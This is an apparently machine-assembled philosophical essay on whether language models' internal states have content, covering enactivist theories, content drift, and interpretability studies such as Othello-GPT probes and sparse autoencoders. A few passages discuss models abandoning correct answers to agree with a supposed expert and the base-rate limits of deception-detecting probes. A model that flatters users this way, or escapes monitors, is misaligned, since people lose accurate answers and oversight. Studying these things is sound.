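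The same history is meant to solve the neo-behaviourist's problems. Interpreters learn concepts such as belief from the practice. On Slors's reading, they also ascribe content to behaviour that is already directed at things, whether or not anyone interprets it, so they do not invent content out of nothing.

The programme depends heavily on the last step, from shaping each other's behaviour to making claims that can be true or false. Hutto and Satne describe this step least. Hutto and Myin say that philosophers can offer only sketches here, and that sciences such as anthropology and developmental psychology must help fill in the details.

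### Objections to the programme

Hutto and Satne (2015) report in *Introduction* that their paper received fifteen replies in the same issue of the journal *Philosophia*. Some were sympathetic. For example, O'Brien and Opie (2015) agreed in *Intentionality lite or analog content?* that progress depends on distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. Other respondents thought the distinction left something out or put things in the wrong order.

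Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, objects that some content lies between contentless directedness and belief. Cognitive scientists describe states in the visual system that register edges, and states in a rat's hippocampus that register the layout of a region. These states seem to have accuracy conditions, though they are not beliefs and rats did not learn them by joining a social practice. Coelho Mollo also mentions evidence that infants are born with representations of objects, number and agency. If only social practice can produce content, then infants, solitary animals and a person who grew up alone have none.

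He agrees with Hutto and Satne that bacteria that follow the earth's magnetic field represent nothing, and that philosophers wasted effort on what the bacteria's magnets were about. His objection is therefore more specific than a general defence of teleosemantics.

Hutto and Satne can avoid Coelho Mollo's objection by accepting Hutto and Myin's view of perception, on which the infant and the rat have only contentless directedness. Coelho Mollo admits this, but he points out that the programme then depends on a much stronger claim, that most of cognition is contentless, and that Hutto and Myin say little in their 2013 book about how to explain memory, planning or mental imagery on those terms. The rat's map makes this a serious problem, because calling the map contentless would not stop scientists from explaining a bad route by saying that the map was wrong about the distance.

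In *Content, Control and Display*, Kim Sterelny agrees that all three traditions have something to contribute, but he objects that representations came before the practices. On his account, our ancestors first evolved complex ways of using representations to control their behaviour. Because cooperation was beneficial, selection then favoured individuals who could detect the states controlling other people's behaviour. Some of these states became public signals of belief and intention, which later helped to shape people's minds and make them more predictable.

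Hutto and Satne could accept the whole sequence and say that the early control states guided behaviour without content. That reply is plausible if the states only triggered responses. But if an ancestor used them to compare plans before acting, they did the job that Ramsey requires of a representation, and Sterelny's order looks better.

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, agree that there is intentionality without content but think that Hutto and Satne describe it too thinly. If it is a tendency to respond to particular targets, then thermostats and missile guidance systems have it too. A living animal is ready for many things at once. When a rabbit eating a carrot hears a rustle in the bushes, the carrot immediately matters less to it and a nearby hole matters more. They call this readiness skilled intentionality and explain it by what the animal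 needs and cares about.

Hutto and Satne could treat this as an improvement to their account, since nothing in it requires content, and Kiverstein and Rietveld say that the two views are compatible. A harder objection draws on Haugeland's distinction between performing properly, which a community can decide, and getting things right, which it cannot. If everyone in a community calls whales fish, the claim is proper by the community's standards but still false. Hutto and Satne agree that truth is more than consensus, so they need to explain how a practice that began with people conforming to one another came to have any other standard of correctness. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that practices are never purely social, because the material world also constrains them. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Le Verrier proposed a planet between Mercury and the sun, and observations showed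 that he was mistaken. This suggestion seems right, but the material world also constrains the hungry frog, so it does not explain why only people's mistakes would count as false.

Miłkowski makes a similar point about double standards. He argues that if a natural explanation of content is impossible for minds, it should also be impossible for language, since nobody has a complete theory of what makes ordinary sentences true either. Applying the argument consistently would mean either accepting that basic minds can have content or denying that any sentence is true, including those in *Radicalizing Enactivism*.

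Hutto and Myin have answered this charge, which other critics also made, by saying that the hard problem is hard only for theories with too few resources. Their own account can draw on what several sciences have found about human culture, so it may succeed where covariance and biological function failed. This answer removes the inconsistency but does not yet show that the extra resources are enough, because a history of how people came to correct each other could be complete without explaining what makes a correction right.

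Other critics complained that the programme puts a gap in evolution between minds with content and minds without it. *Continuity skepticism in doubt* (Hutto and Satne 2017) replies with a sketch of how content could have emerged gradually. Another objection concerns a gap within each person. Carl Sachs, commenting on Hutto and Myin's post, recalls that Mark Lance raised it against Sachs's own similar view, comparing the view to chessboxing, a sport in which players alternate between rounds of chess and rounds of boxing. If seeing is contentless and judging is not, a person who sees that the milk is boiling over would be doing two different things, although it seems like one.

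### A model trained on other people's claims

Hutto and Satne published their programme in 2015, before chatbots like today's existed, so any conclusion about language models has to be inferred from the theory. The octopus on the undersea cable helps show why that inference could support either conclusion. While the octopus only listens, it learns from a practice of asking and telling that it takes no part in. After it cuts the cable and starts to answer, the islander it answers treats its messages as claims and will object if they turn out to be false.

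On one reading, a language model is trained on the record of a practice it does not take part in. The people who wrote its training text were answerable for their claims, but training on that text does not make the model answerable for its output. Pre-training compares the model's guesses with the actual next token, which does not hold it to a standard of truth. At most, training has directed its states at something. People can still read its output as true or false because they already hold claims to that standard.

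On the other reading, a fine-tuned chatbot is more like a newcomer to a practice. People ask it questions, object to its errors and shape its future answers, much as adults do with a child. The model can lack content beforehand, because Hutto and Satne insist that newcomers do not need any. If contentless directedness and shaping by others were enough for children, Hutto and Satne would need a further reason to exclude a machine.

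The most likely reason is that taking part requires caring about the result. Kiverstein and Rietveld explain even a rabbit's intentionality by its needs, and a language model does not go hungry when it is wrong. Haugeland's requirement of commitment is easier to look for in behaviour. A participant in a truth-telling practice should sometimes hold to a claim when others disagree, and withdraw it when an independent check contradicts it. A chatbot that can search for sources or run code sometimes withdraws claims in this way. But models also give up correct answers to agree with a supposed expert, which looks more like conforming than responding to the facts. People do this too, so occasional lapses cannot exclude a model from the practice. If a model changed its answers only to agree with people, it would still be conforming, and Hutto and Satne's distinction between truth and consensus would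 count against treating it as a participant.

Neither reading gives content to the state at layer 19. In Slors's account of the programme, beliefs belong to whole persons, not to the mechanisms in their brains. A chatbot that had joined the practice might therefore claim, and perhaps believe, that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, even though the vector that led to the answer represented nothing. A probe also could not find an internal state whose content the model knows to be false. It could find a state that makes the model likely to deceive, which might be enough for lie detection.

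The problem of rival contents also remains, as a question about whether the state is geared to a likely word, to what people believe, or to the city. Hutto and Satne see no problem when many different things set off the frog's response, because they want only to explain why the frog responds as it does. A commenter on Hutto and Myin's post suspects that directedness will be as hard to specify as content.

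## What happens to content when the world changes

A state's history, its present correlations and the purposes of the people who use it usually support the same answer about its content. When the world changes, they can support different answers. This matters for language models because people go on using them for months or years after their training stops.

Researchers use the word "drift" for at least three different things:

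- staleness: the content stays the same, and the state becomes false because the world has changed;
- content shift: the vehicle stays the same, and what it is about changes;
- vehicle drift: the content stays the same, and a different state comes to carry it.

A probe that worked in January and fails in June might have failed because the model's representation is stale, because its content has shifted, or because the vehicle that carries the content has changed. A map that shows a demolished bridge is stale. A nickname's content shifts when the name passes from one villager to another. When a library moves its catalogue from cards to a computer, the vehicles change, but the entries are still about the same books.

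### More pellets in the pond

Suppose a frog's detector fires at 90% of passing flies and 10% of passing pellets. If *p* is the proportion of targets that are flies, the probability that a firing means a fly is

*P*(fly | firing) = 0.9*p* / [0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)]

If a frog's detector fires for 90% of flies and 10% of other targets, then in a pond where 95% of the targets are flies, the probability that a target is a fly when the detector fires is 0.855/0.860, or 0.994. In a pond where 5% are flies, it is 0.045/0.140, or 0.32. Moving the frog from the first pond to the second doesn't change the detector, but does it change the detector's content?

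If a state is about whatever most probably caused it, the content of the frog's state switches from *fly* to *pellet* once flies make up less than 10% of the targets. This is a bad result, because it counts the frog's mistakes as successes just when they become common.

Other informational theories do not imply the switch. A firing raises the probability of a fly in both ponds, from 0.95 to 0.994 in one and from 0.05 to 0.32 in the other. The mutual information between firings and flies is 0.115 bits in both. On Dretske's strict definition, a firing does not carry the information that a fly is present in either pond, because neither probability is 1. Fodor's theory compares causal connections, which do not depend on how many flies there are, so it implies no change either.

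On Millikan's theory the content is still *frog food*, and 68% of the firings in the second pond are false. This would still be so after many generations, because pellets never feed a frog, so the detector helps frogs survive only when it fires at food. Selection might improve the detector or eliminate it, but would not make it about pellets. Neander's theory also implies no change in content, because the detector still responds to the same visible properties. Structural theories hardly apply here, because a single detector has no relations to other states.

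The answer can change on theories that give interpreters a role. Cappelen and Dever choose the content that would give interpreters the most knowledge, and someone clearing pellets from the second pond might learn more by treating a firing as a sign of a pellet. Akins would ask whether snapping still serves the frog, which it does if the frog gains more than about 3.1 times as much from a fly as it loses on each snap. For Hutto and Myin, the frog is still directed at flies but eats less.

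The same arithmetic applies to probes. Suppose a probe for deception fires on 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 10% of its honest ones. If half the answers in a test are deceptive, 90% of the firings are correct. If only 1% of answers in ordinary use are deceptive, about 8% of the firings are correct. This drop makes the probe much less useful, but it isn't evidence that the direction the probe reads now represents something else.

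### Poland moves its capital

Williams imagines a change in the world to show that a model's success depends on which task it performs. In the example, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". For a while, few people hear the news, and most people would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

If the model's task is to name capitals correctly, its answer is now a failure. If its task is to predict the most likely next word, the answer is still a success, because what people write has hardly changed. The answer also still matches what most people believe:

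| | As a fact about Poland | As a match with common belief | As a prediction of what people now write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | right | right | right |
| After the move, before the news spreads | wrong | right | right |
| After the news spreads | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Even the last column depends on when the text was written. Once the news has spread, "Warsaw" predicts new text poorly but still predicts the model's training text well.

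On Williams's view, a model's task depends on its training history. So in the middle period, a model that has only been pre-trained succeeds, while one that has been fine-tuned with rewards for true answers fails.

This determines whether the answer succeeds, but not whether the internal state behind it is true. Williams allows that a pre-trained model might predict text by first representing the actual capitals. Its state would then become false the day the capital moved, even though "Warsaw" would still be an excellent prediction. If the model instead relied on how often the words occur together, nothing in it would become false until people wrote differently.

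According to ArchDaily's *Equatorial Guinea Relocates Its Capital From Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz*, a presidential decree transferred the capital on January 2, 2026, and gave state institutions a year to relocate. The Government of Equatorial Guinea's *El Gobierno impulsa el traslado progresivo de la Administración Central del Estado* describes a transfer in stages. A model whose training ended in 2025 may therefore be wrong to answer "Malabo" when asked for the capital. This real case is less clear than the Polish example, because the legal capital and the city where officials work can differ during the transfer. An internal state that tracked the seat of government would become false later than one that tracked legal status.

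Someone might also argue that the Warsaw state's content had a date all along. If the state represents that Warsaw was the capital when training ended, it is still true. Alternatively, "is the capital" could refer to the time when the model answers. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar case about place, in which an imaginary system called Lockdown outputs "safe" in Oslo and "unsafe" in Stockholm. The natural reading is that each output is about the city where someone runs the program. Similarly, a chatbot's present tense could refer to a different day each time someone uses it, while the rule that gives it content stays the same. This is the natural way to read an answer to a user, but it does not settle what time the model's internal states are about.

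### A model's present

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used verb tense to estimate which year a model treats as the present. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", but for a late enough year, "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely. In 13 pre-trained models, the year at which this switch happened was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

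Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models for the current year directly. OLMo2-7B's answers to ten such prompts averaged 2016 after pre-training, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. After the first stage of fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten. When the researchers put a different current year in the prompt, the year models gave matched it 94.6% of the time over 351 target years, but the year implied by their tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore state the new date and still use tenses as though its training had only recently ended.

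So the model seems to have no single state for "now" that could date everything else it has stored. The state that controls tense also may not be about time. Simple counts of phrases like "In 2021 there was" in the training text implied almost the same years as the models did. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found a direction in OLMo2-7B through which the year affects the tense, and changed the tense by copying values along it from one prompt to another. In the early layers this worked more than 90% of the time even when the copied values came from four-digit numbers that were not dates.

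In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six fine-tuned models on 1,342 facts of kinds that often change, such as who governs a state or coaches a football club. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama-2 named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. They distinguished such outdated answers from confabulations, which name someone with no record of holding the post. On average, 31% of the outdated answers had less uncertainty than the model's median correct answer.

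A linear probe separated facts that had changed since training from those that had not, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95. This is surprising, because nothing that happens after training can affect a model with fixed parameters. If an election could have gone either way, the model would respond identically to a given question about the winner, whoever won. The probe can therefore detect at most how likely a fact was to change, not whether it did, perhaps based on the kind of fact, since clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners.

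Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe reads each model's own state of knowledge. They gave pairs of models the same questions about positions whose holder had changed after one model's training ended and before the other's did. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, so the scores do not depend on the question alone. But the probes may be responding to whether the year in the question falls within the model's training period.

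The models also made little use of the information. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction found by comparing average vectors for outdated and correct answers, none of 300 outputs changed in Llama-2, and fewer than 10% changed in the other two models. Adding the direction at great strength lowered the scores of outdated answers, but its effects on correct answers followed the same pattern. The models therefore produced outdated answers in much the same way as correct ones, as one would expect if the content had stayed the same and only the world had changed.

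### Twin Earth, slow switching and "Madagascar"

The best-known argument that surroundings affect content comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In 1975 he imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have matched in every relevant internal respect, yet Putnam held that "water" meant H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. If he is right, two internally identical representations can differ in content because of their surroundings.

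Tyler Burge considered a person who, unlike Putnam's two speakers, is secretly moved from Earth to Twin Earth. Philosophers call this slow switching. On the first day, the traveller points at a glass of XYZ, calls it water, and is mistaken. After years of drinking the liquid and discussing it with the locals, the traveller's word "water" plausibly refers to XYZ, at least in ordinary conversation there. The same words about the same glass would then have gone from false to true without the traveller noticing. Staleness can therefore turn into a content shift, given enough time and contact with the new surroundings.

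A name can come to refer to something different through ordinary use. Evans's 1973 example was "Madagascar", originally a form of a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied the name to the island. He intended to use it as others did, so on Kripke's account the chain of uses seems to lead back to the mainland, but today the name clearly refers to the island.

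Evans explains the change with his idea of a dominant source, which Cappelen and Dever illustrate with another of his examples. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first their beliefs about "Turnip" come mostly from the man who left, so they are wrong about the stranger. As they see more of the stranger, he becomes the dominant source of their information, and eventually the name refers to him.

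A model with fixed parameters can't go through this process. If someone took such a model to Twin Earth, its users there would type "water" and mean XYZ, but their conversations wouldn't change its parameters. In this respect the model is more like an old book than a traveller. We read "Madagascar" in a text written before the mistake as a name for the mainland, however people use the name now.

Cappelen and Dever allow one exception: reference could shift when people's interests change, even if the stored information does not. This is because they doubt that anyone can decide which source is dominant without considering what interpreters care about. The content of a fixed model would then depend on events that have no effect on the model. That seems acceptable for an output that people have to interpret, but less so for an internal state that is supposed to explain the output.

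A system that keeps learning is much closer to Burge's traveller. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that adjusts its own categories as it sees new patients, until it disagrees with many of its original training labels. It might have become better than its trainers at recognising cancer, in which case its content has stayed the same and its accuracy has improved. Or it might have started to track a different category that is medically more useful, or an arbitrary mixture of blood chemistry, in which case its content may have shifted. Counting its disagreements with the old labels would not distinguish these cases. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many such questions have no answer yet, and will get one only as people settle on ways of interpreting these systems.

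### How recent must the history be?

Teleosemantics also has to explain when a state's function changes. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that selection favoured for flying, but flying is no longer their function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths (1993) and Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) therefore proposed the modern history theory, which holds that functions depend on recent selection. Selection requires variation, which a trait may lack for a long time. Schwartz (1999) added that the trait keeps its function during such a period if it is still useful.

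Shea calls his account a "very modern history" theory because it includes what an individual has recently learned and, for organisms, what has recently kept it alive. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the disposition to clap soon has the function of making the parent smile, whatever clapping did for the child's ancestors.

Shea stops short of basing functions on future benefits. Almost any behaviour could turn out to be useful through a series of lucky accidents, so a theory that did so would assign far too many functions. A future benefit also can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

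For a model with fixed parameters, the most recent relevant history is the last step of training, however long ago that was. The model has undergone no selection or learning since then, and because it is not an organism, its continued existence does not give it functions on Shea's account. If training gave the Warsaw state the function of tracking Poland's capital, the state still has that function after the capital moves to Kraków, so its content is then false.

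If Schwartz's addition means that the Warsaw state keeps its function only while it is useful, the state might lose that function when the capital moves. It would then have no content instead of false content, which is a stranger result. A defender could reply that the function belongs to the whole mechanism that retrieves capitals, which is still useful for other countries. This is a good reply, but it makes whether the state has content depend on how broadly we describe the mechanism.

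Further training would not necessarily shift the state's content either. If new text calls Kraków the capital, training will correct the answer by making the prompt about Poland lead to a different state, and the old state can still be about Warsaw. For the content to shift, the same state has to persist while what it helps predict changes. Suppose a model trains each year on letters from Evans's village, and one direction is always active at the word "Turnip". In the early years the direction helps predict sentences about the man who left, and later it helps predict sentences about the stranger. If such states can be about people at all, a theory based on recent history implies that the direction comes to be about the stranger. The theory gives no exact date for the change, just as the history of most names gives none.

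A model can also get newer information by reading. If it finds a report of the move online, it may answer "Kraków" without any change to its parameters. Just as a thermometer needs no adjustment to show today's temperature, the model needs no new function for this, because training has already favoured states that carry information over from the prompt.

A model's parameters still hold the old information, which can conflict with the documents it is given. Current documents could correct the model, but old ones can make its answers less current. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports an experiment with questions from BoolQ, a reading test, with and without their accompanying passages. It found that outdated passages often pulled models back towards older answers, even when the models seemed to have newer information.

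### When the vehicle moves

A well-known example of vehicle drift comes from mice. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues tracked thousands of cells in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly explored a familiar place. A different set of place cells was active each day, and any two days' sets shared only about 15–25% of their cells. But the shared cells kept their preferred locations, and the researchers could still read a mouse's position accurately weeks later. Neuroscientists call such changes representational drift.

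A network could undergo a complete change of this kind without behaving differently. For example, if an activation vector is (3, 1) and the next layer reads it along the direction (1, 0), the result is 3. If the vector and the direction are both rotated by 90 degrees, the vector becomes (−1, 3), the next layer reads it along (0, 1), and the result is still 3. A researcher's old probe, which still reads along (1, 0), now gets −1, so it fails even though the rest of the network uses the state exactly as before.

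Directions in real models also move, even when nobody is training them. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models. It compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which a model assembles that concept. In 15.4% of the 493 combinations of model and concept, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.1. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites evidence that directions can also change dramatically during a conversation.

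*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed changes during training by comparing saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, from after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It described the activation vectors of all three with one shared set of units, called features. The two later checkpoints performed about equally well and shared most of the features with the largest effects on the output. But some important features were specific to one of them, so the model's internal states kept changing after its performance had levelled off. The researchers' labels suggested that features present from early on shifted from particular tokens towards grammatical roles.

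That last result could be a content shift instead of vehicle drift. The two are hard to separate because researchers usually find a direction by using labelled examples. If the same labels lead to a new direction at a later layer or checkpoint, this shows only that both directions correlate with the same property. To show that the same content has moved to the new direction, researchers would also need evidence that the model now uses the new state in the way it used the old one.

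Theories of content differ in what would count as such evidence, as they do about the other kinds of change:

| Theory | When an old state becomes false | When the same vehicle gets new content | When a new vehicle carries the old content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and use | When it occurs without the condition it represents | When the system comes to use information about something else, or, on some versions, when the most probable cause changes | When it carries the same information and the system uses it in the same way |
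| Teleosemantics | When the condition that selection or training made it track no longer holds | After enough new selection or learning | When selection or training has given it the same function |
| Structural correspondence | When the relations it belongs to no longer match those in the world | When a different match comes to explain the system's success | When it has the same place in the pattern of relations |
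| Inherited reference | When what a name's users or a model's output say of its bearer is no longer true | When something else becomes the dominant source | When the chain of use continues in the new form |
| Interpreters | When the most useful description of the system makes the state false | When another description becomes more useful | When the old description fits the new state equally well |
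| Akins on the senses | Perhaps never, since the signal may not be about the world | If it has content, perhaps when it serves a different need | If it has content, perhaps when it serves the same need |
| Hutto, Myin and Satne | Never in a basic mind, though a claim in a shared practice can become false | Never in a basic mind, though new selection or learning can change what a state is geared to | Never in a basic mind, though another state can take over the same guiding role |

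## What experiments on models can show about content

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, and that we don't need to choose a theory of representation first. They take five conditions from the main theories and find evidence that language models meet each of them:

- information: probes can recover facts about the world from activation vectors;
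- causal power: changing those vectors changes the output in the expected way;
- reasoning: models use their internal states in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning;
- structure: relations among the states mirror relations among things such as colours and directions;
- selection: training keeps parameters that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps useful traits.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nothing in a language model could represent anything. But theories can agree that a state represents something and disagree about what. The Warsaw state carries information about a word, a common belief and a city, so all three contents meet the first condition. On the last condition, Goldstein and Levinstein say that the function of a model's parameters depends on their role in reducing the loss, and in pre-training the loss depends only on the next token. They accept that structure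 alone does not determine what a state refers to, and say that what models represent is still an open question.

One of Patel and Pavlick's (2022) own examples shows why structure leaves open what representations are about. They gave GPT-3 small grids of 0s with a single 1, and a few examples naming the direction of the 1. Examples of north and east were enough for GPT-3 to name south and west correctly. It also adapted quickly when the experimenters rotated the whole scheme so that the words no longer had their usual directions. GPT-3 seems to have learned how the directions relate to one another, but only the examples determined which way was north.

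The evidence for the five conditions comes from different systems, including GPT-3, Llama-2 and a small model trained on a board game. Goldstein and Levinstein do not show that any single state meets all five.

### A model that has only seen moves

The board-game model comes closest. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

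Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The model received no rules and no information about which squares were adjacent. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained it again. The retrained model's error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

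They then trained a non-linear probe, a small network, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained model.

The researchers altered this information to find out whether the model used it. They would choose one square, perhaps one with a white disc, and adjust the activation vector in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also drew on unaltered information and partly restored the original disc. If the model used the encoded board, it should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The researchers also tested boards that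 no legal game could produce, so the model could not have learned responses to them individually in training. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the doubt that a non-linear probe in this experiment might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, answered this doubt with linear probes, which are much less able to do so. Linear probes trained to identify discs as black or white were right only about 75% of the time, but those trained to identify them as the current player's or the opponent's were right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding the matching direction to the model's vectors also flipped a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves.

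Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from whether it belongs to the current player, and vice versa. But the current player's discs are black on one turn and white on the next, so a direction that follows ownership does not follow colour. "Black disc" would therefore have been a poor description of the state, even though a good enough probe could recover the colour from it. Nanda and colleagues call the two contents "mine" and "yours", but the model predicts both players' moves and has no side of its own, so "belongs to the player whose turn it is" is more accurate than "mine".

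*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this against a stricter baseline, a board on which no disc ever changes colour. A linear probe for ownership closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the model must keep track of the flips. The result does not depend on one network design either. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

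### How general is the board?

The encoded board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves could often be decoded at an earlier layer than the whole board. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. But altering the encoded board still changed the model's predictions in late positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that the model uses thousands of narrow rules, instead of a few general ones, to work out moves from positions.

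A second version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games, raises a more serious doubt. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports Vafa and colleagues' tests of such a model. When two different sequences of moves lead to the same board, the same moves are legal next, yet the championship model would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. A non-linear probe could still recover the board from the championship model with an error rate of 9.4%. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has a general representation of the board, and comparing different routes to the same position is a much better test.

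The model trained on random games did not have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that it followed the rules well, though the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58.

These experiments are strong evidence against the view that a model trained on sequences can only have states about the next token. When the experimenters changed one disc in the model's representation of the board, the predicted moves changed as the rules required. But the experiments don't show whether such states are about the world or only about the record of it. The random games had no physical discs, and no players who could be mistaken about the position. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello are a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. So a representation of the board is also a summary of what may follow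 in the text.

Work on chess hints that a model might represent facts about the world separately from facts about the people who produced its data. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that Adam Karvonen extended the Othello findings to chess, and that his model could also estimate the players' skill. Skill is a fact about the people who produced the record, but it helps to predict the next move, as the position on the board does. Similarly, a language model might have one state for where Poland's capital is and another for what the writer of a text thinks.

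### Labels for features

In Othello, the researchers knew what to look for. In a model trained on ordinary text there are far too many possibilities to train a probe for each one, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to find candidates without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of directions from a long list:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

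Each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is how active that direction is. Researchers call each of these units a feature. Training reduces the sum of the error in the rewritten vector and a penalty that grows with the total of the *f*s. The penalty makes most features inactive on any given piece of text. Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) could be 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a total activity of 7. It could also be 5 times the third, with a total of 5. Both are exact, but training favours using the third direction alone because the penalty is smaller.

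An autoencoder can produce millions of features, so researchers have another language model label them. The labelling model receives passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "references to coffee". It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and researchers score the label by how well the predictions correlate with the feature's actual activity. The label therefore depends only on which text activates the feature, not on how the feature affects later computation.

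Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such labels on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Some worked well. One feature at layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, so it is probably not about one English word. When the researchers increased its activity, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

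A feature at layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" turned out to respond to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "coffin" without the intervention and words such as "casket" with it. The object in the story stayed the same and only the word changed, which is excellent evidence that this feature is about a piece of text. Layer 29 is close to the end of the network, where the output token is determined, so a feature about a token is less surprising there than at layer 18.

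Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Another, labelled as discussion of climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues also wrote lists of ten terms to fit the labels of five coffee-related features in layer 18. The intended feature was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. They chose their examples to illustrate problems and did not estimate how common they are, but the examples show that a feature's label is not enough to establish its content.

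The list of features also depends on how researchers build the autoencoder. Ronge and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's work in which an autoencoder with about a million features had one feature for San Francisco, an autoencoder with four million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training shared about 30% of their features. Othello-GPT is a rare case in which researchers can check features against known answers. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 features of the board state, although later work did better.

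### When any algorithm fits

Researchers can go further and test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They map its activation vectors to the algorithm's variables, change a variable by changing the vector, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. If it does, the network seems to have states that represent those variables.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be any function, because under mild assumptions some mapping will align a network with almost any algorithm. If every input produces a different vector, a big enough look-up table can assign each vector whatever value the algorithm needs. The experimenter can also use the table in reverse, to find a vector that produces the required output. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues took language models with random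 parameters, which could not work out who receives something in a sentence, and aligned them perfectly with an algorithm for that task.

This is Newman's objection applied to algorithms instead of maps. Limiting the mappings makes a good fit informative again. If a mapping has to be linear, for example, most networks will not fit most algorithms. But the result then depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

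Baker and colleagues give a reason for such a limit by distinguishing information that is merely present from information in a format the rest of the system can use. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them a great deal before a simple readout could recover it. Each layer of a language model begins by applying linear operations to its input, so whatever a linear probe can detect is also readily available to the next layer. This seems a better reason to prefer linear mappings than the fact that they are easy to study. In Othello-GPT, the same preference supported the interpretation that the model represents the ownership of pieces rather than their colour. It will not help to decide between two interpretations when linear probes can detect both candidate contents, as may be the case with truth and accepted opinion.

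Agreement among several methods may help less than it seems to, because the methods are closely related, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They assume that a vector is a sum of pairs, each combining an item with its role. For example, "The actor will see the chef" becomes *actor* as subject, *see* as verb and *chef* as object. From this assumption they derive vector arithmetic, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and the copying of activations from one run to another. The versions they derived performed about as well as the standard ones.

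If a probe, an autoencoder and an intervention all find *chef* in the same vector, they may all be detecting one structure, so their agreement does not amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Zhang and McCoy used simple sentences so that they could assume which concepts the vectors encoded. Their results concern how a model arranges *chef* and *actor*, and would be the same whether its states were about people or about words.

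### More than one correct decomposition

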